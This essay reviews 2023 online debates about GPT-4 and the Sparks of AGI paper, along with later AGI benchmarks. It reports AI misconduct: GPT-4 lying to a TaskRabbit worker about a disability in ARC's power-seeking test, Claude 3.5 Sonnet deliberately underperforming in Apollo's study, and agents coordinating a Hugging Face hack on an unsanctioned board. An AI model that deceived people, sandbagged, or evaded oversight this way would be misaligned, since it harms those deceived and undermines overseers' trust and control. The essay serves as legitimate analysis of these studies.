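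OpenAI used the experts' findings to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. It also had a copy of GPT-4 follow written rules to sort each answer into one of four types: a good refusal, an evasive or rambling refusal, forbidden content, or a safe and helpful answer. OpenAI rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and for not refusing harmless ones. By its own count, GPT-4 complied with forbidden requests 82% less often than GPT-3.5. The company acknowledged that users could still get around the refusals with "jailbreaks", prompts written for that purpose.

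lionkor called the results "targeted censorship", quoting GPT-4's statement that it could not endorse smoking. The quotation comes from an example of OpenAI making the model less strict. A user had asked where to find cheap cigarettes, and an early version refused. The newer one gave the health warning that lionkor quoted and then listed places to buy them.

johnohara asked a better question. GPT-4 wrote that it "cannot and will not" help with weapons, but an early version had done so, and johnohara wanted to know whether OpenAI had removed the information or only made it inaccessible. The training made refusals more likely without deleting what the model had learned, which is why jailbreaks could work.

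Several people noticed that the same stage of training also made GPT-4 much less well calibrated. Before it, when GPT-4 gave an answer a probability of 80%, the answer was right about 80% of the time. Some LessWrong users found the change alarming. Paul Christiano, who ran ARC at the time, explained that people who rate answers prefer the most likely one, so the training pushes a model to give that answer every time instead of 80% of the time. He did not think the model was lying.

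### ARC's test

ARC's researchers tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources by putting it in a simple program that ran its commands and returned the results. The model could also write out its reasoning and hand tasks to copies of itself. According to ARC, the researchers gave it the goal of gaining power and becoming hard to shut down. They asked it for plans, then went through the steps with it, such as renting a server or sending a deceptive email to a chosen person.

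ARC concluded that the versions it tested were ineffective at the overall task. This is weak reassurance, because ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further on the task), which might have made it more capable. ARC also did not have the final version, which OpenAI said could handle longer texts and was in some cases better at solving problems. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement would need both fine-tuning and the final version. Christiano agreed that the tests were not yet convincing evidence about dangerous abilities, and saw them mainly as practice for later tests. OpenAI did use fine-tuning in its safety tests before it released gpt-oss in 2025, training the larger model to be as dangerous as its staff could make it in biology and cybersecurity.

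In an episode that became famous, according to OpenAI, the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The model wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

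The transcript in ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* is much less impressive:

1. The researchers' instructions said that the model could not solve CAPTCHAs and should hire a human to open an account with 2Captcha, a service that solves them. They also supplied a TaskRabbit login, a false name and a debit card with $250.
2. The model had no web browser. A researcher typed and clicked on its behalf, and described each page to it in text.
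3. The worker opened the account, but logging in required another CAPTCHA. The model proposed giving the job to a copy of itself, which could not have solved it either. The researcher deleted this and wrote in a hint that the worker could help.
4. The worker solved one CAPTCHA and the site presented a second. The question about robots, and the lie, came at this point.
5. The worker answered again. The model left a five-star review and a 10% tip before it returned to the login page, where the CAPTCHA had expired. The researcher stopped there.

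So the model did not think of hiring somebody, needed a person's help when it got stuck and never logged in. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued similarly in her newsletter in June 2023 that the model had acted far less independently than news stories implied. ARC Evals explained that it had allowed such help to explore abilities just beyond what models could do alone. The account of the lie still holds, because although the researchers had given the model a false name, nobody had told it to claim a disability.

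### Alarm, suspicion and jokes

Commenters in March 2023 had only OpenAI's account of ARC's test. AJRF called the footnote describing the set-up the "scariest thing" they had read about AI, but quoted it without the finding that GPT-4 had failed. Christiano thought the test was much less likely to cause a disaster than GPT-4's release, because ARC's researchers watched every step and ordinary users would not. On 30 March the developer Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT, which let users run GPT-4 in much the same kind of loop as ARC had.

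sharemywin suggested that GPT-4 might have passed the test because it was "really good at hiding" its intentions. PoignardAzur described the same worry in more detail: a model could guess that researchers were studying it and play dumb, so that they would give its successor more resources. PoignardAzur did not think this realistic for GPT-4, and credited OpenAI with being "surprisingly prudent" to test for autonomy at all.

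The transcript supports that judgement. The model's mistakes were clumsy, and it wrote out its plan to deceive the worker where the researchers could read it. But the general worry has since gained support. In December 2024 Apollo Research, a British group that tests models for deception, reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet deliberately did badly on arithmetic questions after reading that its developers would remove the skill if it scored well.

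Many replies to AJRF were jokes. stubybubs said a program trying to earn money and copy itself wanted "to start a family", and cwkoss hoped to retire and keep a "nest" of AI agents that paid rent. oezi made up an FBI report from shortly after GPT-5's release, in which two copies of the model trick their operators, steal passwords for Microsoft's cloud and spread to unknown servers.

GPT-5 did not escape when it was released in August 2025. But a year later, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, described how OpenAI's agents had used an unsanctioned message board over several days to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They were writing for METR, which began as ARC's testing team.

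## Did commenters think GPT-4 was close to AGI?

Few people in e0m's launch thread called GPT-4 an AGI outright. Commenters argued more about whether its critics would ever accept that a machine was intelligent.

### Moving the goalposts

maxdoop accused the sceptics of the "AI effect", the habit of no longer counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. The comment imagined a critic retreating step by step, from calling the model a fancy word predictor to admitting that it passed exams and read images but insisting that it was still useless. UniverseHacker agreed and put GPT-4 "in the general realm of human intelligence". Another jump of the same size, they wrote, would greatly surpass human abilities and endanger humanity. hnfong thought that people fifty years earlier would have called a computer that aced school exams a form of AGI, whereas critics now wanted it to outdo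 all of humanity.

Other Hacker News users defended the sceptics. lolsal wrote that the goalposts had always stood in a row, so it was natural to look to the next one after a machine passed the first. TaupeRanger wrote that the goalposts had not moved in 70 years. Following the physicist David Deutsch, TaupeRanger defined the goal as a system that could create good new explanatory theories, and argued that GPT was no closer to it than ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

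History supports hnfong here. In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to reach the core of human intellect. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, and hardly anyone called it generally intelligent. But there was a good reason not to, because it could only play chess. People had learned that the test was weaker than it looked, much as lolsal described. maxdoop's list was also a little unfair, because it attributed several real critics' objections to one imaginary critic.

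UniverseHacker's forecast depended on the size of the jump to GPT-4. The AI critic Gary Marcus, in an article that Communications of the ACM republished, judged that GPT-4 was quantitatively better than its predecessors but not qualitatively different, with much the same limits. GPT-5, released in August 2025, did not greatly surpass people overall, though later models have done so in parts of mathematics.

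oska rejected the whole idea of artificial intelligence as "a science fiction conceit". Machines could learn tasks under human direction, as AlphaZero had learned Go, but they were not alive and had no curiosity or agency, and expecting intelligence to emerge in them was magical thinking. adamhp and red75prime both pointed to the human brain, a physical object that is intelligent. This is a good answer to the claim that nobody could ever build an intelligent machine. It doesn't show that a language model is one.

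aaroninsf called AGI "a distraction". Criminals and governments could already use such tools for surveillance, disinformation and impersonation, and no machine had to match a human for that to cause havoc. The example was a joke about "Bank Runs as a Service", in which fake videos of panicking investors spread on social media. Silicon Valley Bank had collapsed four days earlier. Within a year, fraudsters in Hong Kong used a video call full of faked colleagues to persuade an employee of the engineering firm Arup to transfer about $25 million. aaroninsf was right that such harms would not wait for anybody to agree on what AGI is.

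Another commenter, semicolon_storm, had not seen anyone claim that the recent breakthroughs were AGI. Eight days after the launch, Microsoft's researchers came close.

### What the Sparks paper claimed

The researchers had tried an early, text-only version of GPT-4 for months before the model's release. Sébastien Bubeck, the paper's lead author, recalled on Microsoft's podcast *AI Frontiers* that they began as anyone might, with math puzzles and the analysis of poetry. The New York Times noted in *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning* that outside experts could not verify the results, because the version tested had not been fine-tuned to avoid hate speech and other unwanted content. Microsoft said the public version was less powerful.

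"Sparks of AGI" took its definition of intelligence from a 1994 newspaper editorial signed by 52 academics, most of them psychologists. The editorial defined intelligence as a very general mental ability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas, learning quickly and learning from experience. The researchers then gave GPT-4 tasks in mathematics, programming, law, medicine and other fields, an approach they admitted was informal and somewhat subjective.

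"Sparks of AGI" concluded that GPT-4 "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI system. The paper added that GPT-4 did not come close to doing everything a person can do, and that it arguably lacked one ability in the paper's own definition, learning from experience. GPT-4 could use what a user told it within a conversation, but its parameters did not change afterwards, so it did not learn in any lasting way. Many people who argued about the title seem to have missed this.

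In the best-known experiment in "Sparks of AGI", researchers asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for describing diagrams in code. The model had to arrange shapes into a body, legs, a head and a horn without seeing the result, and it produced a crude but recognisable animal. The researchers repeated the request over a month while OpenAI was still working on the model, and the drawings improved. To check that GPT-4 had not just copied code from the web, they gave it an altered version of its own code with the horn removed and asked it to put the horn back, which it did in the right place. This is fairly good evidence that the model could connect code with the parts of a picture.

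Another task was to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail so they would stay up. ChatGPT's older model suggested balancing the eggs on the nail. GPT-4 laid the book flat, arranged the eggs on it in three rows of three, put the laptop on the eggs, and finished with the bottle and the nail. This plan is sensible because it spreads the laptop's weight over all nine eggs. But it was a single striking answer, and "Sparks of AGI" did not report how often GPT-4 solved similar puzzles with other objects.

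"Sparks of AGI" documented failures more systematically. Asked for 7 × 4 + 8 × 8, GPT-4 gave 88 instead of 92. On 100 sums of this kind with numbers from 0 to 9, it got 58% right, and with numbers between 99 and 199 it got none. When told to write down the steps first, it got every sum right with numbers up to 40 and 90% with numbers up to 200. It likewise said there were 13 primes between 150 and 250, but found all 18 when asked to list them first.

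Writing out the steps did not help with everything. In "Sparks of AGI", the researchers asked GPT-4 for a short poem whose last line used the words of the first in reverse order and still made sense. GPT-4 began with "I heard his voice across the crowd", which makes no sense with its words reversed. A person would choose the first line with the last in mind, but GPT-4 wrote one word at a time without revising earlier ones. The researchers thought real planning might need more than predicting the next word.

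### Statistics and neurons

In the Sparks thread, one commenter compared calling GPT-4 "just a statistical model" to calling people a bunch of atoms. Another replied that nobody means atoms limit what people can do, but "statistical model" does imply a limit. The reply gave the example of a simple text-search tool, which can't parse some languages however well somebody tunes it. A third commenter objected that nobody knew of any such limit for GPT-4.

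There is a limit, but it depends on how people use the model. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a Transformer can solve only a restricted class of problems if it has to answer at once. They also proved that letting it write intermediate steps removes much of the restriction, and GPT-4's sums are a small example of the difference. The commenter who replied was therefore right to ask about limits, but wrong to suppose that calling the model "statistical" is enough to show where they are.

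Others argued that brains are also just neurons, and that artificial networks might differ from them only as a propeller differs from a flapping wing. This is the point adamhp made to oska, and it has the same weakness, which is that plenty of things made of simple parts are not intelligent.

### Do mistakes disprove intelligence?

One user wrote some pointless Python code that GPT-4 was unlikely to have seen and asked GPT-4 what the code would print. The code starts with x = 0 and runs 100 times, adding 5 to x until it passes 50 and 1 after that. If x is ever 90, the code prints a message. GPT-4 correctly worked out that x reaches 55 after 11 rounds and ends at 144. It then wrongly said that x is never 90, although x passes through every whole number from 55 to 144.

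Another commenter replied that intelligent people make mistakes too, and that a mistake caused by poor training is different from one caused by a lack of general ability. That is true, but it means that a single failure or success shows little, and the pattern of successes and failures matters more. A person who can follow x from 0 to 144 would almost never miss 90 on the way, so GPT-4's errors suggest that its abilities are related to each other differently from a person's.

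Commenters could also mistake a correct answer for a wrong one. The Sparks paper includes GPT-4's rhyming version of Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. The proof assumes that a finite list contains every prime, multiplies them together and adds one, and says that the result has no prime factors. One user called this false because 2 × 3 + 1 = 7, which is prime. But the proof assumes a complete list of primes, and {2, 3} is not complete. If the list were complete, no prime could divide the new number, which is the contradiction that completes the proof. GPT-4's proof was sound, though Euclid's proof is one of the most widely printed in mathematics.

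### The tiger on the equator

GPT-4 might have memorised the old riddle about a hunter who walks a mile south, a mile east and a mile north, ends up where he started and sees a bear. (He is at the North Pole, so the bear is white.) "Sparks of AGI" therefore used a new riddle, in which a pilot flies exactly 24,901 miles east, arrives back at camp and finds a tiger in the tent. Asked for the tiger's species, GPT-4 worked out that the camp was on the equator and named a species that lives there.

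"Sparks of AGI" presented GPT-4's answer to a riddle about a tiger and a pilot who flies 24,901 miles east around the globe as a sign of common sense "grounding", meaning that the model connects words to the things they stand for. A commenter in the Hacker News thread on the paper objected that 24,901 miles is the length of the equator, and that a web search for the number brings up the answer. The objection is mostly right, although GPT-4 still had to combine the number with a fact about tigers. The number is needed to place the pilot on the equator, because a pilot can circle the globe eastwards from any latitude. But a system can do all of this with facts from text, so the riddle is evidence of reasoning in a few steps and only weak evidence of grounding.

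The same commenter said that GPT-4 could not know what "white" or "bear" represents. Another commenter asked what knowing that would mean, and the two did not agree on a test.

### "First define AGI"

Several commenters thought the claim in "Sparks of AGI" was useless without an agreed definition of AGI. One proposed defining AGI and testing for it, ignoring how the system works inside. Another replied that a system might pass even the Turing test and still fall well short of people in many areas.

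In March 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego reported a version of the Turing test in which judges chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine. The judges took GPT-4.5, which was told to play a particular character, for the human 73% of the time, but this did not settle whether GPT-4.5 was an AGI.

Commenters in the Sparks thread defined AGI in very different ways. One user would be impressed by a robot that could clean the garden and fetch the groceries. Another wanted a system trained on no more data than a person takes in over a lifetime. A third cited GPT-4's score of 96 on an IQ test, just below average, and its superhuman results on some language tasks, but wrote that it was "not an AGI yet". Someone asked how that conclusion followed from the evidence.

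### An advertisement?

Some commenters dismissed "Sparks of AGI" as marketing. Microsoft had announced Copilot for its Office programs six days before the paper appeared, and one user found it sad that a company might have built an early AGI and was using it to sell subscriptions. Microsoft's conflict of interest was a good reason to want outside tests, but its incentives were mixed, because its licence to OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI and OpenAI's board had the right to decide when OpenAI had built it. In February 2024 Elon Musk sued OpenAI and cited the paper to argue that GPT-4 was already AGI and therefore outside the licence. He dropped that suit in June. In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel would have to confirm any declaration by OpenAI that it had built AGI.

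Another user gave GPT-4 the headline and asked for a critical Hacker News comment of about 100 words. The resulting comment called the claim intriguing but expressed scepticism, on the grounds that such models relied on pattern recognition and "impressive mimicry". The user wrote, "sounds about right!" The exchange works well as a joke about the forum but proves little in either direction. Text predictors should be best at imitating familiar kinds of comment, and a predictable objection can still be correct.

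### The discarded title

A separate thread, item 35281527, discussed hidden passages that the Twitter user DV had found in the LaTeX source of "Sparks of AGI". LaTeX leaves out any text that follows a percent sign on a line, but arXiv lets anyone download the source, where that text is still visible. The most quoted passage was an earlier title, "First Contact With an AGI System".

Some commenters called the revelations clickbait, and they were largely right. Researchers routinely discard titles, and this one revealed no hidden experiment, but it shows that the researchers considered calling GPT-4 an AGI without qualification. The published title claimed only "sparks" of AGI, so it was the more careful of the two, though critics who had not seen the discarded one thought it reckless.

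### The tests commenters set

Some sceptics said what would change their minds. One in the Sparks thread asked only that an AGI solve straightforward logic puzzles that it "provably didn't see before". GPT-4 often failed at these, such as the altered river crossing, but later models have met this standard. At the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, which the organisers had kept secret until the contest.

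stefl14 set two tests while arguing about how neural networks learn. Developers train them by gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters a little at a time to reduce errors. naasking had cited proofs that Transformers can in principle carry out any computation. stefl14 answered that this is a very low bar, because being able to represent a program does not mean that training will find it. Small adjustments work when nearly right answers lie close to right ones, which is often untrue of algorithms and proofs. If training could find such things, language models would be advancing mathematics and physics, or would at least "have a good go" at ARC-AGI.

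ARC-AGI is a set of puzzles that François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, published in 2019. Each one shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. GPT-4o, a 2024 successor to GPT-4, solved about 5%. In December 2024, a version of OpenAI's o3 trained on some of the public puzzles solved 76%, or 88% with far more computing power. So a model passed stefl14's easier test in less than two years.

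Chollet did not consider o3 an AGI. He thinks AI falls short of AGI as long as people can still invent tasks that are easy for them and hard for AI. o3 scored about 3% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of such tasks released in March 2025, but Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 85% in February 2026. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions, followed a month later, and the leading models initially scored below 1%. A Hacker News commenter later accused Chollet of moving the goalposts, because his 2019 paper had offered the original puzzles as a measure of general intelligence. The accusation has some merit, though each new set also exposed a real weakness in the models.

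Commenters on the Sparks paper had trouble agreeing on whether a proof by GPT-4 was right. One called a step nonsense because the model had not explained why x² + y² is at least 2xy. Another pointed out that this follows from the fact that (x − y)² can't be negative, so the step was valid.

Computer-checked proofs avoid that problem. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). Anthropic's Claude found the proof with Alpöge's guidance. It was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

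In October, OpenAI had also released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the answers to hard problems. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction. The same month, OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Douglas, Gross and colleagues, a committee of outside experts, accepted the result in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), but said that the proof gave too little credit to earlier human work.

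These results meet stefl14's harder test, at least for mathematics and mathematical physics. stefl14 was right about GPT-4 but wrong about the method, because gradient descent can train a model to propose promising steps and a checker can reject the bad ones, so gradient descent does not have to find a proof directly.

TaupeRanger's test is different, because a proof can show that a statement is true without explaining anything about the world. The best-known version of the test is now from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. According to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), Hassabis has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. No AI system has produced a theory of that kind. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI found that recent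 models reused existing ideas in research tasks and struggled to pick out the main findings. But TaupeRanger's claim that GPT was no closer than ELIZA looks much weaker than it did in 2023.

### A score for GPT-4

In October 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio, Gary Marcus and many colleagues published the sort of definition that the Sparks thread had asked for. *A Definition of AGI* defines AGI as an AI that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult's thinking. It divides that thinking into ten abilities, each worth ten points, taken from a standard psychological theory of intelligence.

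GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-4 earned eight points for general knowledge and six for reading and writing, but none for solving unfamiliar problems or for storing new long-term memories. GPT-5 also got zero for storing memories. Several people in the Sparks thread had said that memory was what GPT-4 lacked, including one who thought that GPT-4 with better storage and recall would be an AGI. They were right that it lacked memory, though its other scores suggest that adding memory would not have been enough to make it an AGI.

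The total depends on the choice to weight all ten abilities equally. When Hacker News discussed the paper, one user complained that it measured what was easy to measure and left out awareness.

Bubeck moved to OpenAI in late 2024 and continued to make bold claims. In October 2025 he announced that researchers using GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had found existing solutions that the person maintaining a list of open problems did not know about. Bubeck deleted the post and explained that he had meant a literature search, which he still considered valuable. Much the same confusion between finding an answer and working one out ran through the 2023 threads, but this time an expert had helped to cause it. Within months, AI systems did solve some of Erdős's open problems.

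Experts still disagree about how close AGI is, partly because they mean different things by it. In February 2026, four academics at the University of California, San Diego argued in *Nature* that existing language models already qualify, since nobody expects a person to be perfect or to master every field. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind who helped popularise the term AGI, puts the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, provisionally 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). The researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation in Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026).
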